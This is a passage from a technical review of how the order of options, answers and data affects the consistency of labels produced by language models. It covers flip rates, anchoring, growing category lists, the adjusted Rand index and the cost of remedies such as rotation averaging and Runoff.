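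The two columns for examples compare three or four arrangements instead of two, which gives each label more chances to flip. Even so, the worked examples clearly matter, since moving them after the sentence cut Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy by 26 percentage points. Their grouping can matter too. *Seeing the Unseen* (2026), a study of illicit online promotion, found that when the prompt held 32 or more examples, sorting them by label gave lower accuracy than mixing them.

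At temperature 0.7, reversing the list of options changed significantly more labels than a plain rerun did for six of the ten models tested by Wang, Zhou and colleagues. For Grok 4.3, Qwen3.7-Plus and the two DeepSeek models, the difference could be chance. Those four also generated the most hidden text before answering, which may have made their reruns noisier. Wang, Zhou and colleagues conclude that all ten models are sensitive to option order, because they assume that temperature 0 is deterministic and that any change in labels must come from the reordering. That conclusion is too strong for some of the models. They report no plain rerun at temperature 0, and DeepSeek V4 Pro's labels varied noticeably between identical runs at that temperature in the linguistics test by Tichý and colleagues.

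### Accuracy and stability can move apart

As with plain reruns, a steady accuracy score can hide flips, because labels that become right cancel out labels that become wrong.

Wang, Zhou and colleagues measured accuracy and flip rates while changing one part of the set-up at a time, using Qwen3-8B and five datasets. The version of the model that reasons before answering was 3.0 points more accurate than the standard one, but its flip rate under a reversed list was 9.4 points higher. Removing the list of label meanings from the instructions lowered accuracy by only 3.7 points but raised the flip rate by 48.8 points. Without the label meanings, only the examples showed that 5 now meant "very negative", contrary to the usual convention that a higher score is better.

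Replacing the numbers with words such as "neutral" raised accuracy by 1.3 points and the flip rate by 59.5 points. The rise in flips is odd, because reversing a list of words doesn't change what any word means. If the procedure swapped the words on the worked examples as it had swapped the numbers, it would have mislabelled those examples, and many of the flips would be an artefact of the mislabelling.

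Of the factors tested, only shortening the scale consistently improved both accuracy and the flip rate. Merging five steps into three raised accuracy by 25.0 points and cut the flip rate by 16.3 points. The equivalent for intent labels is merging categories that labellers confuse, which loses the distinctions between those categories.

An ordered scale also has two natural orders, while a list of intents has none, which limits how far these numbers carry over to intents. Shuffling a scale at random can remove a helpful cue. Gupta, Pantoja and colleagues (2024), in *Changing Answer Order Can Decrease MMLU Accuracy*, found that between 6% and 27% of the right answers from ten open models became wrong after a shuffle. They suggest that part of the loss came from breaking the logical order in which more than 95% of the questions had listed their answers.

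Mistakes on a scale also differ in size. Changing "negative" to "very negative" is a small error, and a researcher can average a 3 and a 4, but nothing lies halfway between "fix code" and "write text". Reversing a numbered scale also differs from other reorderings, because a model that keeps answering 5 moves from one end of the scale to the other.

### Why the order matters

According to *Soft Contextualized Encoder For User Defined Text Classification* (2026), labels from a prompt depend on the order of the options because a language model reads the list as a sequence and encodes each word's position. Researchers have proposed two more specific causes, which *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2025) defines. Token bias is a preference for a particular answer symbol, such as "A", whatever it stands for, and position bias is a preference for a place in the list,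 such as the top or the bottom.

A bias toward the first option is difficult to separate from a bias toward the letter "A", because "A" is normally listed first. In *Swap, Replicate, Read the Mass* (2026), a small decision model called Laya chose "A" with a probability of 0.83 when it stood for "poor people" and 0.84 when it stood for "rich people". Either bias could explain why the probability barely changed.

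To separate the effect of an option's position from that of its number, Lin, Seth and colleagues (2026), in *Overwhelmed by Choice*, numbered long lists backwards, so that the first option had the highest number. The models still favoured options near the top of the list, which suggests that the bias comes from position. With shorter lists, the favoured position depends on the model. On four-option questions in *SCOPE* (2025), ChatGPT and Llama models tended to choose the first option, while Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Pro tended to choose the last.

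A lean towards one place is only half of the problem. When every option appears equally often in every position, Ok and colleagues show that

$$\mathrm{sd}(f) = F \times \mathrm{sd}(g)$$

Here $f$ is the share of all answers that land in each position, $g$ is the same share for the flipped questions alone, and sd is the standard deviation across positions. When an answer is stable, the model picks the same option wherever it is listed, so its picks land once in each position. Only flipped questions can therefore make the totals uneven.

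Answers can be spread evenly across the list even when many of them change with the order of the options. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) randomised the order of five options, and 22.1% of Claude's 29,580 answers in one domain were the option listed first, against an expected 20%. This slight excess could come from a few answers that nearly all switched to whichever option was listed first, or from many switches that mostly cancelled out.

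Ok and colleagues also tested a correction that estimates a model's preference for each letter and divides it out. The flipped answers were then spread more evenly across the letters, but almost as many answers flipped as before. Letter preference therefore seems to affect which letter an uncertain answer changes to more than whether it changes.

Huang and colleagues found that reordering the lower-scoring options can also change the answer. For 20-option questions, they had Qwen3-8B score each option alone, then shuffled only the options outside its top three. This changed 15.3% of the answers, nearly as many as a full shuffle (17.8%). The top three options kept their places and letters, so a preference for particular places or letters among them can't explain the changes.

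### Long lists and reasoning models

Labelling prompts can have very long lists of options. *TRACER* (2026) gives Claude Sonnet 4.6 all 77 banking intents in one prompt. It does the same with all 150 intents of another dataset, for which the model occasionally returned labels that weren't on the list.

Flip rates rise with the number of options. In Huang and colleagues' tests, Qwen3-8B's rate rose from 4.7% with two banking intents to 17.0% with 20. This seems to be because longer lists more often leave the model without a clear favourite. When scoring each option alone gave the favourite a probability of at least 0.999, shuffling changed 7% of the answers. When the favourite's probability was below 0.8, shuffling changed more than a third. The model's probabilities when given the whole list were high in both cases, so they are a poor guide to which answers will flip.

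Lin and colleagues tested lists of up to 640 options, though they measured accuracy and the position of the chosen option, not how often the choice changed when the options were reordered. With 160 possible diagnoses for a medical case, three open models made between 46% and 81% of their choices from the first fifth of the list, although the right answers were spread evenly. GPT-5.4 was far more accurate than the open models, but its accuracy still fell from 98.5% with five options to 77.5% with 160. Padding the prompt with irrelevant text did much less damage than adding options. *Pushing the Boundaries of Multiple Choice Evaluation to One Hundred Options* (2026) reached a similar conclusion with a spelling task, attributing the failures to models choosing by position when the choice became too hard.

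Written reasoning doesn't reliably reduce the effect of option order, and in small models it can increase it. In *Swap, Replicate, Read the Mass*, a nine-billion-parameter model changed its answer on 40% to 67% of questions, depending on the topic, when two options swapped places. With its reasoning turned off, the range was 18% to 27%. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) asked four small models to explain their choices first. Three then leaned more strongly towards the position they already favoured, and the fourth switched to favouring the other position, more strongly than before.

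Option order affects larger models too. *Tampered ML* (2026) had models choose between a sound research design and a flawed copy of it, and Claude Opus 4.6 showed one of the most visible order effects. When it chose the sound design in only one of the two orders, its explanation identified the real flaw 92.0% of the time, so those answers weren't lucky guesses. But choosing between two documents is a different task from picking one of 77 intents, and the reasoning results on longer lists come from small or old models.

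### Remedies and what they cost

The simplest change is to replace letters or bare numbers with neutral identifiers, such as "Option_1". This needs no extra requests, whether the list has five labels or 77, but it addresses only a preference for particular symbols. In Wang, Zhou and colleagues' tests, neutral identifiers raised accuracy by 6.5 points and made labels less sensitive to the arrangement of the worked examples. They did not reduce sensitivity to the order of the options, for which the flip rate rose by half a point.

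Randomizing the order for each conversation also takes one request per conversation. It stops any one category from always having the best position, which protects the totals more than the individual labels. The remaining errors can still distort the totals for rare intents. If position alone decides 5% of the labels, a random order spreads those labels evenly over the list. Each category gains one percentage point if there are five, or about 0.065 points if there are 77, which is a lot for an intent whose true share is 0.1%. The researcher also has to save the order used for each conversation, or nobody can reproduce the labels.

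Averaging over permutations reduces the effect of option order on individual labels. The software gives the labeller the same conversation with the options in several orders, then averages the probabilities or takes a vote. Using every possible order would completely remove the dependence on order, but five labels have 120 orders and 77 labels have about $1.45 \times 10^{113}$. The usual compromise is to use only the rotations of one list, which takes five requests for five labels and 77 requests for 77 labels.

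On the 20 banking intents, averaging over all rotations of the option list cut Qwen3-8B's flip rate from 17.0% to 10.3% and GPT-6 Luna's from 5.9% to 2.8%. Some flips remain because rotation leaves each option with nearly the same neighbours, and those neighbours depend on the starting order.

Using only one list and its reverse takes even less compute. According to Ok and colleagues, combining the two results leaves about a third fewer questions whose answer changes with the order. But accuracy rose by only 2.8 points, while the share of questions with the same wrong answer under every order rose by 6.2 points, so some of the added stability came from settling on a wrong option.

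Huang and colleagues propose a method called Runoff for long lists. The model first scores each label alone with a yes-or-no question, so list order cannot affect the score. The software keeps the top few labels, usually three or four, and averages over the rotations of that shortlist. For models that always give the same answer to identical requests, this brings the flip rate to zero. On the banking intents, Qwen3-8B was 1.3 points less accurate with Runoff than with averaging over all 20 rotations, but took 77 milliseconds per question instead of 308. With three to six options, Runoff was slightly slower than full rotation.

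The table compares the costs for one conversation, assuming that Runoff keeps three of five labels or four of 77.

| Method | Requests, 5 labels | Requests, 77 labels | Label entries read, 5 labels | Label entries read, 77 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral identifiers or one random order | 1 | 1 | 5 | 77 |
| One list and its reverse | 2 | 2 | 10 | 154 |
| All rotations | 5 | 77 | 25 | 5,929 |
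| Runoff | 8 | 81 | 14 | 93 |

Runoff saves work by having the model read fewer labels. A company that runs its own model can process the conversation once and reuse the result for each yes-or-no question, but one that pays for each request may have to send the conversation 81 times. When conversations are long, this could make Runoff as expensive as full rotation.

Another option for long lists is to split them into groups, have the model pick the best label from each group, and then have it choose among those. With groups of up to ten, 77 labels need nine requests. Lin and colleagues found that grouping raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy by about 20 points with 160 options, as did combining answers from shuffled lists.

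Measuring the flip rate on a sample beforehand shows whether any of this is worth paying for. Labelling 300 conversations twice with the options in the same order and once in a shuffled order takes 900 requests, even with 77 labels. If the shuffle changes 10% of the labels, the margin of error on that figure is about ±3.4 percentage points.

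## The order in which the model writes its answers

Researchers often put several questions about a conversation into one prompt because that costs less than sending each question separately. For the slow-script conversation, they might ask what the topic is, what the user's goal is, and whether the user reached it. The model writes its answers in sequence, and each answer becomes part of the text it uses to write the next. Asking the same questions in a different order can therefore change the answers.

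### How an earlier answer affects a later one

If $x$ is the prompt with the conversation, $a$ is the first answer and $b$ is the second, the probability of the pair is

$$P(a, b \mid x) = P(a \mid x)\,P(b \mid x, a)$$

With the order reversed, the probability is $P(b \mid x)\,P(a \mid x, b)$, which equals $P(a \mid x)\,P(b \mid x, a)$ in a true probability distribution. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Probability Consistency in Large Language Models*, prove this for sequences of any length and any fixed order of the tokens.

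A trained model can break this rule. It learns to predict $b$ after $a$ and $a$ after $b$ from different examples, and ordinary training doesn't force the products to match. According to *Reviving Any-Subset Autoregressive Models with Principled Parallel Sampling and Speculative Decoding* (2025), even models trained to predict text in any order can be expected to agree across orders only with unlimited data and capacity.

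*CONTESTS* (Wagner, Slavutsky and Abend, 2024) had models fill in two neighbouring missing words in either order. All the models gave probabilities that were inconsistent between the two orders, and among those that write from left to right, the larger ones were less consistent. Luo and colleagues trained 27 small GPT-2 models on the same neuroscience papers, with the tokens running forwards, backwards or in a scrambled order. Largely the same passages were hard to predict for the forward and backward models, but the forward models did slightly better and the scrambled ones much worse. Both studies tested old models on ordinary text, so we can infer little from the size of these gaps about labels from a current model.

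At temperature 0, the order can matter even for a perfectly consistent model. Suppose a labeller has these probabilities for the slow-script conversation:

| | Goal met | Goal not met | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fix code | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| Write text | 0.45 | 0.00 | 0.45 |
| Total | 0.70 | 0.30 | 1.00 |

"Write text" with "not met" has a probability of zero because the model wrote the email. It never changed the script, so the labeller could pair "fix code" with either "met" or "not met". If the prompt asks for the goal first, the labeller writes "fix code" (0.55 against 0.45) and then "not met" (0.30 against 0.25). If the prompt asks about success first, it writes "met" and then "write text". Both answers change, although the probabilities are the same. At temperature 1, each pair would appear equally often under either order, so the order effect comes from the setting that makes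 reruns more repeatable.

The topic label can also affect the goal label. A model that has just written "programming" is probably more likely to choose "fix code" than one that has written "office correspondence". For the same conversation, the record might read "programming, fix code, not met" if the model writes the topic first, then the goal, then success, but "met, write text, office correspondence" if it writes them in the reverse order. A company would then count the same user as a frustrated programmer or a satisfied letter-writer, depending on the order.

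### The anchoring experiments of 2024

The best-known evidence comes from Stureborg and colleagues. They had GPT-4 rate news summaries from 1 to 10 in a single answer, first for coherence (how well the sentences fit together), then for consistency (whether the facts match the article), fluency and relevance. GPT-4's scores for coherence and consistency had a correlation of 0.979, compared with 0.315 for the human experts' scores. They call this an anchoring effect, after people's tendency to stay close to a number they have already seen.

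It's unclear how much of this large gap comes from writing the scores together, because the paper's main text doesn't compare this result with scores from separate requests. GPT-4 may have treated both qualities as general merit, in which case it would have rated them alike even if asked for each score separately. The experts also gave most summaries a 4 or 5 out of 5 for consistency, and such a narrow range tends to lower a correlation.

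*LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a study of essay scoring, makes a related objection. Raw correlations between traits aren't by themselves evidence of a halo effect, in which one overall impression influences every rating, because people who write well in one respect often write well in others. After adjusting for this, the study found no credible evidence that models show more halo than trained human raters, but it leaves the question open.

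A second experiment by Stureborg and colleagues tested order directly by having GPT-3.5 rate the same four qualities with coherence in each position in turn. The model's rank correlation with the experts on coherence was 0.400 when coherence came first, 0.391 when it came second, 0.359 third and 0.368 fourth. The decline is small and not quite steady, and the figures come without margins of error. Both experiments are now mainly of historical interest.

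Both experiments used quality ratings rather than categories. Quality ratings all run from low to high, so a summary that seems good can get high marks for everything, but labels such as "programming" and "fix code" have no such order. The numbers therefore can't be carried over to intent labels, although the mechanism can, since the model sees its earlier labels just as it sees its earlier scores. Some of this influence is desirable, because judging whether the user reached the goal requires first deciding what the goal was.

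### Newer tests of joint questions

In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) repeated the position test more thoroughly with six open models. The models scored stories on six criteria and summaries on four, from 1 to 5, without explanations. A criterion's position significantly affected its score in 58 of the 60 combinations of model and criterion. The gap between a criterion's best and worst positions averaged 0.21 to 0.53 points, depending on the model and dataset, and the largest gap was 0.80. The researchers changed the order of the criteria in the prompt and the answer together, so either change could have caused the effect.

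Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, used yes-or-no verdicts, which are closer to labels. Two models judged answers to medical and scientific questions against a list of criteria, with one criterion per request or all of them in one request. Judging all the criteria together lowered accuracy, measured as agreement with the majority of three stronger models rather than with people, in seven of eight settings. It also lowered agreement between repeated runs in seven of eight. The smaller model, Qwen2.5-3B, approved more criteria when it judged them together, while the larger GPT-OSS-20B changed much less.

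Approvals increased most for criteria early and in the middle of the list. If earlier verdicts were the main cause, approvals should have increased least at the start, where few verdicts precede each criterion. Handling many criteria at once seems a better explanation for that judge.

The closest evidence for categorical labels supports the same conclusion. In *Researchers waste 80% of LLM annotation costs*, Pipal, Vogel and colleagues (2026) had eight commercial models label tweets for relevance, topic, stance and whether they described a problem or a solution. Seven of the models stayed within 2.2 percentage points of their single-question accuracy when a prompt contained up to ten questions, and lost between 1.6 and 6.1 points when it contained 25. The eighth, GPT-5-nano, lost 15.5 points with 25 questions. Padding a four-question prompt to the length of the 25-question one did not cause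 a similar loss, so the extra questions lowered accuracy, not the extra text.

Asking three questions about a conversation together is therefore unlikely to reduce accuracy much. But tweets are shorter than most conversations, and these figures measure accuracy, not flip rates. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash with one criterion per request and with whole lists of criteria. Its main conclusions held in both setups, but they concern how the models compare with cheaper classifiers, so many individual verdicts could have changed without affecting them.

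### Reasons before or after the label

A prompt can also ask the model to explain its label. The label depends on the explanation only if the model writes the explanation first. Asking for an explanation after the label can still change the label, because the request is part of the prompt. The distinction is less clear for models that reason in hidden text before answering, since they reason before writing the visible label even when the prompt asks for the label first.

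Experiments disagree about whether a model should explain its verdict before or after giving it. Zhang and colleagues found that a verdict followed by an explanation was the most accurate format in five of eight settings, while a verdict with no explanation was the most repeatable. They suggest that explaining first can lead a weak judge to the wrong verdict. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), removing the explanation before the verdict generally made judges less consistent on easy comparisons. On hard ones, weaker models often became much less consistent, while a few of the strongest held steady or improved slightly. *From LLM-anation to LLM-orchestrator* (2025) reports that step-by-step reasoning barely improved sentiment and toxicity labels. The choice is probably worth testing for each model and set of categories.

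A more specific risk of forcing a label at the very start is that the model may have been about to write something else. Some software reads the label from the model's first token, or blocks every token that isn't an allowed label. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) tested this in *The First Token Is Not the Verdict* by asking open models with at most eight billion parameters to choose the better of two responses. The prompt asked for a single character, but on a set of technical questions, three Qwen3 models would have begun with something other than a verdict for 12% to 49% of the response pairs.

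On 924 such pairs, swapping the two responses flipped the forced verdict 89.7% of the time. When the models could write first, the verdict flipped 47.5% of the time. In nearly all of the forced flips, the model chose whichever response was listed first. Forcing an early label can therefore make the effect of option order look much worse than when the model writes freely first. Accuracy changed by less than a point in seven of ten conditions, so measuring it would have done little to reveal the problem.

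Even when a model gives its label first without being told to, that label isn't always its conclusion. The judges in that study opened with one answer but ended their reasoning with the other on 0% to 5.5% of pairs, depending on the model. A program that saves only the opening label would miss the final answer in those cases.

Explanations written after a label are also poor evidence of how the model chose it. In *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026), small open models acting as judges largely rewrote their explanations after seeing a suggested label, even when their verdicts stayed the same. A reviewer convinced by the explanation for "fix code" might have been just as convinced by one for "write text".

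### Several labels in one answer

A model writes its labels one at a time, even when the prompt allows several for the same question. *Large Language Models Do Multi-Label Classification Differently* (Ma, Chochlakis and colleagues, 2025) examined the probabilities behind each label that Llama 3 models wrote for emotions, moral themes and the contents of boxes. At each step, the models usually gave nearly all of the probability to one label and almost none to the others, including the labels they wrote next.

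When a model writes its first label, the second most probable label is a poor predictor of what it will write next. On tweets with 11 possible emotions, that label was not the next one written in 48% to 69% of cases, depending on the model. If it wasn't next, it usually didn't appear at all. So if "fix code" has a probability of 0.97 and "write text" has 0.02, the model may write "fix code" and then add "write text", add "learn a concept", or stop. The probabilities also gave little indication of when the models would stop.

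The first label was more accurate on average than the second, which gives some support to treating the first as the main one, but only Llama models were tested. A model may also have a habitual order unrelated to importance. *The Canonical Order Problem* (2026) found that Gemma 3 models listed the members of a set more reliably when they started with the usual first member, and much less reliably when they had to continue from several members in shuffled order. Those lists contained facts rather than labels, but the result is a reason to be cautious about making a model write its labels in an unfamiliar order.

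Training can change which order works best. In *Training LLMs Beyond Next Token Prediction*, Yang, Feng and colleagues (2025) trained models to make four yes-or-no decisions about each text, using each of the 24 possible orders. On toxic comments, Qwen2.5-1.5B reached 67.9% accuracy with the default order and 74.3% with the best one. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 84.2% and 85.8%. Picking the best of 24 results exaggerates the gain somewhat, and the four Llama and Qwen models each had a different best order. A company that trains its own labeller could test several orders, but these results don't show which order to use in a prompt.

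### Comparing the remedies

Stureborg and colleagues recommend asking for one judgement per request, so that the model doesn't see its earlier answers. But separate answers may be inconsistent. The model might label the goal "fix code" in one request and, in another, report that the user succeeded based on the email. Researchers can address this by asking for the topic and goal separately, then including the chosen goal in the question about success. The answer about success then depends on the goal, as the researcher wants, but a wrong goal will still make that answer misleading.

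Randomizing the order of the questions takes no extra computation but, like randomizing the order of the options, does little to improve individual labels. Averaging over several orders helps more. Xu and colleagues found that in six of 12 cases, averaging scores over different orders of the criteria gave significantly better agreement with people than averaging the same number of runs in one order. Random orders worked about as well as balanced ones. For a vote on topic, goal and success, only the three orders that put the goal before success make sense.

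The estimates below assume a conversation of 2,000 tokens, 24 possible topics, ten possible goals and a yes-or-no question about success. Each full question adds 300 tokens of instructions, and each yes-or-no question about a single label adds 50.

| Method | Requests per conversation | Input tokens |
|---|---|---|
| All questions together, in a fixed or random order | 1 | 2,900 |
| One request per question | 3 | 6,900 |
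| All questions together, in each of the three sensible orders | 3 | 8,700 |
| One yes-or-no question per label | 35 | 71,750 |

Asking four questions separately about 100,000 texts takes 400,000 requests instead of 100,000. Pipal and colleagues estimate that putting all four questions and 25 tweets into each prompt cuts the bill for a mid-priced model from about $337 to under $50, but part of that saving comes from batching the tweets. According to Rao and Callison-Burch, the cost of asking questions separately also rises more slowly than the number of requests.

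Asking a yes-or-no question about each label, as the first stage of Runoff does, removes the order of labels from the answer but doesn't reliably improve the labels. When Ma and colleagues tried this with Llama 3 70B, F1 rose from 0.39 to 0.43 on emotions but fell from 0.59 to 0.51 on moral themes, compared with the labels the model wrote in sequence. They also had the model compare every pair of labels, with "none" as an extra option. This did worse than the yes-or-no questions on both emotions and moral themes, and it takes 28 requests for seven labels, or 3,003 for 77.

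Another method from the same paper needs only a single answer and gives each label the highest probability it reached at any step. F1 stayed at 0.39 on emotions and rose to 0.63 on moral themes, but the method requires access to the model's probabilities, which some providers don't offer. *Koa-decision* (2026) proposes training a model to give probabilities for all the labels in a single step. This takes one request and removes the order of writing, but it is only an option for someone who can train the model.

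## Shuffling the dataset

If a model labels each conversation in a separate request, from a fixed list of categories, the order of the dataset can't affect the labels, because no request contains anything from another conversation. The order can matter in open labelling, where the categories the model creates for early conversations are already on the list when it reaches later ones. It can also matter when a researcher puts many conversations into one prompt to save money, because the model then has the other conversations and its earlier labels in context as it writes each new label.

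### How a growing list depends on order

Suppose a model labels four short requests one at a time. It reuses a category from its list if one fits and otherwise adds a new one.

- A: fix the bug in this Python script
- B: explain why this Python script is slow
- C: explain this clause in my lease
- D: correct the mistakes in this letter

In the order A, B, C, D, the model creates the category "programming" for A and reuses it for B. That category fits neither C nor D, so the model adds "explanation" for C and "correction" for D. In the order C, B, D, A, it creates "explanation" for C and reuses it for B, which also asks for an explanation. It then creates "correction" for D and reuses it for A, since fixing a bug is a kind of correction.

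| Order | Final categories |
|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | programming (A, B), explanation (C), correction (D) |
| C, B, D, A | explanation (B, C), correction (A, D) |

Each choice is reasonable, and the model followed the same rule both times, but "programming" covers half of the requests under one order and doesn't exist under the other. Setting the temperature to 0 wouldn't help, because nothing in the example is random. Some prompts probably make the problem worse. For example, the advice in RAILS to prefer established categories favours those added to the list early.

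The problem is older than language models. *What is Wrong with Topic Modeling?* (2016) uses Langley's definition, under which a learning program has an order effect if it forms different knowledge structures when given the same data in different orders. The paper's examples include clustering algorithms that process data piece by piece.

### Comparing groupings whose categories differ

Cohen's kappa can't compare the two runs above, because it needs both labellers to use the same categories. The adjusted Rand index (ARI) ignores the names of the categories and looks at pairs of conversations instead. Let $N$ be the number of possible pairs, $S_1$ and $S_2$ the number of pairs that each run puts in the same category, and $S_{12}$ the number that both runs do. Then

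$$\mathrm{ARI} = \frac{S_{12} - S_1 S_2 / N}{\tfrac{1}{2}(S_1 + S_2) - S_1 S_2 / N}$$

The term $S_1 S_2 / N$ is the number of shared pairs expected by chance if the categories keep their sizes but their members are assigned at random. An ARI of 1 means the groupings are identical, 0 means they agree no more than chance, and negative values mean they agree less than chance.

Four requests make six pairs. The first run puts only A and B together, while the second puts B with C and A with D. No pair is together in both runs, so the ARI is (0 − 0.33) / (1.5 − 0.33), or about −0.29. The unadjusted Rand index, the share of pairs that both runs treat the same way, is 0.5 because three of the six pairs are apart in both runs. When a dataset has many small categories, almost every pair is apart in any grouping, so the unadjusted index is high even for two unrelated groupings.

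### GPT-4.1 with a growing list

Soroka, Chopra and colleagues (2025) tested this kind of labelling on user goals in *Unsupervised Evaluation of Multi-Turn Objective-Driven Interactions*. They had GPT-4.1 label 250 conversations from each of five datasets: real chats from the public collection LMSYS-Chat-1M, programming help (Code-Feedback), insurance underwriting, web shopping (WebShop), and a mixture of database queries, terminal commands and knowledge-base questions.

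For the first conversation, the model was prompted to give the user's high-level intent in three to five words. For each later conversation, it was given the existing categories and instructed to select "one or more" of them, or to define a new one if the intent didn't fit.

To compare two runs, Soroka and colleagues drew a confusion matrix for each dataset. The cell in row $i$ and column $j$ counts the conversations in category $i$ in the first run and category $j$ in the second. If the runs agree, each row and each column has only one filled cell, and sorting the matrix puts those cells on the diagonal. If the second run splits a category from the first, the matching row has several filled cells. Soroka and colleagues conclude from these matrices that the method is unstable and that its categories depend on the order of the data.

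The mechanism makes that conclusion believable, but the experiment gives little idea of how large the effect is. It has two runs per dataset and reports no index of stability, although an ARI could be calculated from the matrices. It also has no rerun with the data in the same order, so some of the differences could be ordinary variation in GPT-4.1's answers. On the shopping data, the model put every conversation in one category, "Online Shopping and Purchase", which is completely stable but gives a shop no information about its customers.

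The way the software stored labels may also have added some instability. In the prompt that the paper prints for the insurance data, one entry on the list combines three categories: finding an industry code, recommending policy limits, and checking whether a company is a small business. Policy limits and small businesses also have their own entries. The software seems to have stored each combination of labels as a new category. If so, a conversation labelled "policy limits" in one run and "policy limits, small business" in the next would count as having moved, even though the main label was the same. The paper notes that allowing several labels can stabilise the results when the categories are known in advance, but storing combinations as new categories could make the results less stable.

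### Clustering before naming

Soroka and colleagues propose a method that creates the groups before it names them:

1. **Summarise.** A language model describes the user's goal in each conversation in free text. For specialised data, the prompt includes a short paragraph of context.
2. **Embed.** An OpenAI embedding model turns each summary into a list of 1,536 numbers.
3. **Cluster.** The k-means algorithm divides the summaries into a number of clusters that the researcher sets in advance. This number should be higher than the number of goals actually present.
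4. **Describe.** A language model sees ten random summaries from a cluster and ten from outside it, then writes a description that fits only the first ten.
5. **Merge.** The software finds the two clusters with the most similar descriptions and asks the model whether to combine them, showing it sample summaries from both. If the model agrees, it writes a new description for the combined cluster. The process ends when the model has rejected all the remaining merges.

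The model summarises each conversation separately and k-means clusters all the summaries at once, so early conversations don't set the categories for later ones. Clio, Anthropic's system, starts similarly. Some randomness remains, because k-means usually begins from random starting points and the model gets random samples of each cluster. Merging is also sequential, so an early merge changes the description that later comparisons use.

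Two runs of this method matched closely on three of the datasets but not on Code-Feedback or the insurance data. Soroka and colleagues suggest that these two are hard because they can be divided in more than one way. Programming conversations could be grouped by type of question or by programming language, and insurance conversations by underwriting task or by type of business. The same ambiguity made A and B move in the toy example, and clustering doesn't resolve it. As with the GPT-4.1 baseline, the evidence for which datasets were stable is a visual comparison of two runs.

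Another possible cause is that k-means grouped the summaries partly by how the model had phrased them. In the paper's prompt for describing one insurance cluster, all three summaries from inside the cluster open with "Based on the input log" and continue as a numbered list. All three from outside it open with a different stock phrase and state a single goal. Six summaries are too few to establish this, but asking for every summary in the same format would be an easy precaution.

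### Sample size and the number of categories

The number of categories also depends on how much data the method receives. Soroka and colleagues ran their method on half of each dataset and on all of it:

| Dataset | Conversations in full | Categories from half | Categories from all |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | 1,000 | 21 | 41 |
| Code-Feedback | 1,000 | 20 | 43 |
| Insurance | 380 | 6 | 11 |
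| WebShop | 351 | 4 | 8 |
| Databases, terminal and knowledge base | 1,043 | 18 | 42 |

A larger sample contains more rare goals, so some growth is natural, but it's odd that the count roughly doubled everywhere, even for a narrow task like shopping. The cause is probably the starting number of clusters, which caps the final count. The paper recommends an overestimate but doesn't give the values used. If the researchers started with more clusters for the full datasets and the model merged a similar share each time, the count could have doubled even without any new goals.

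Other evidence suggests that new categories should become rarer as the data grows. *TopicGPT* (Pham, Hoyle and colleagues, 2023) had GPT-4 build a growing list of topics from Wikipedia articles and from summaries of bills in the US Congress. For both, the number of new topics that survived a later clean-up levelled off after about 600 documents.

*Dial-In LLM* (Hong, Ng and colleagues, 2024) tests several starting numbers of clusters instead of guessing one. It clusters sentences from customer service calls using each number, and a specially trained language model judges whether each cluster is coherent. The software picks the number with the highest ratio of good clusters to bad ones, keeps the good clusters, and repeats the search on the remaining sentences. The trained judges agreed with people on 89% to 98% of clusters, depending on the model. However, the paper compares the final groups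 with human groups, not with a second run, so it's unclear whether the search would find the same number of clusters twice.

A headline such as "users come to the chatbot for 41 different purposes" is therefore hard to interpret without the sample size and the clustering settings.

### Fixing the list first

The main remedy is to use open labelling only to build the list of categories, then freeze the list and label every conversation again, one request at a time. If the model relabels the four requests in the toy example this way, using the finished list "programming, explanation, correction", their order no longer matters because the list is the same for each request. Two categories still fit each of requests A and B, so their labels could change with a rerun or if the categories are listed in a different order.

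In *Iterative Topic Taxonomy Induction with LLMs*, Brady and Islam (2025) used two passes of this kind on 4,510 political advertisements from Facebook and Instagram, which they had grouped into 73 clusters. In the first pass, they gave a small Llama model sample advertisements from one cluster at a time and asked it, yes or no, whether an existing topic described them. If the answer was no, the model wrote a new topic. In the second pass, it chose a topic for every cluster from the finished list of 15, with "other" as a last resort.

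In the first pass, the model invented the topic "border security" for one of the clusters. In the second pass, when it could see the whole list of topics, it gave that cluster a different topic and assigned "border security" to none of the others.

But the list still depended on the order of the first pass. Brady and Islam processed the clusters in the arbitrary order the clustering software had numbered them, and they leave the effect of other orders to future work. Their list has separate entries for "voting", "voting rights" and "election integrity". The model's choice between such similar options in the second pass could easily be unstable, and another order might have produced one broad category instead of three.

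Pham and colleagues measured how much this matters, using a method that also builds a list of topics before assigning them. GPT-4 built the list from 1,000 bill summaries, starting from two example topics, and GPT-3.5-turbo then gave 15,242 other bills one topic each. They repeated the process, changing one thing at a time, and compared the resulting groups of bills with those from the original run.

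| Change | Topics on the list | ARI with the original run |
|---|---|---|
| None (plain rerun) | 79 | 0.92 |
| Same 1,000 bills, shuffled | 118 | 0.63 |
| A different sample of bills | 73 | 0.61 |
| Three more example topics | 123 | 0.59 |

Shuffling the same bills changed the groups about as much as replacing them with different bills. The models are now old, and the test used only one shuffle. Part of the drop in the ARI may come from the longer list of topics, because splitting a topic in two separates pairs of bills even if both halves make sense. The test also used the lists from before a clean-up step that merged similar topics and dropped rare ones. That step cut the original list from 79 topics to 24 and might have brought the runs closer together.

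Pham and colleagues describe these results as stable, partly because an older statistical method, LDA, had an average ARI of only 0.55 between its own runs. Agreement with the bills' human-assigned topics also hardly changed after the shuffle, with the ARI falling from 0.42 to 0.40. However, the shuffled list gave a different picture of what the bills were about.

Freezing the list therefore keeps results comparable within a study, or between studies that share the list. If a company builds a new list every month, some of the apparent changes in what its users want will come from which conversations were used to build each list, and in what order. Keeping one list avoids this, but new uses will then end up in "other" or in a category that fits them badly.

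A researcher can also build the list from several shuffles, keep the categories that recur, and merge near-duplicates before freezing the list. Building the list requires a sufficiently capable model. In the 2023 tests, GPT-3.5-turbo produced 151 topics and the small Mistral 7B produced 1,418, most of them too specific to be useful.

### Asking for one answer about 2,000 items

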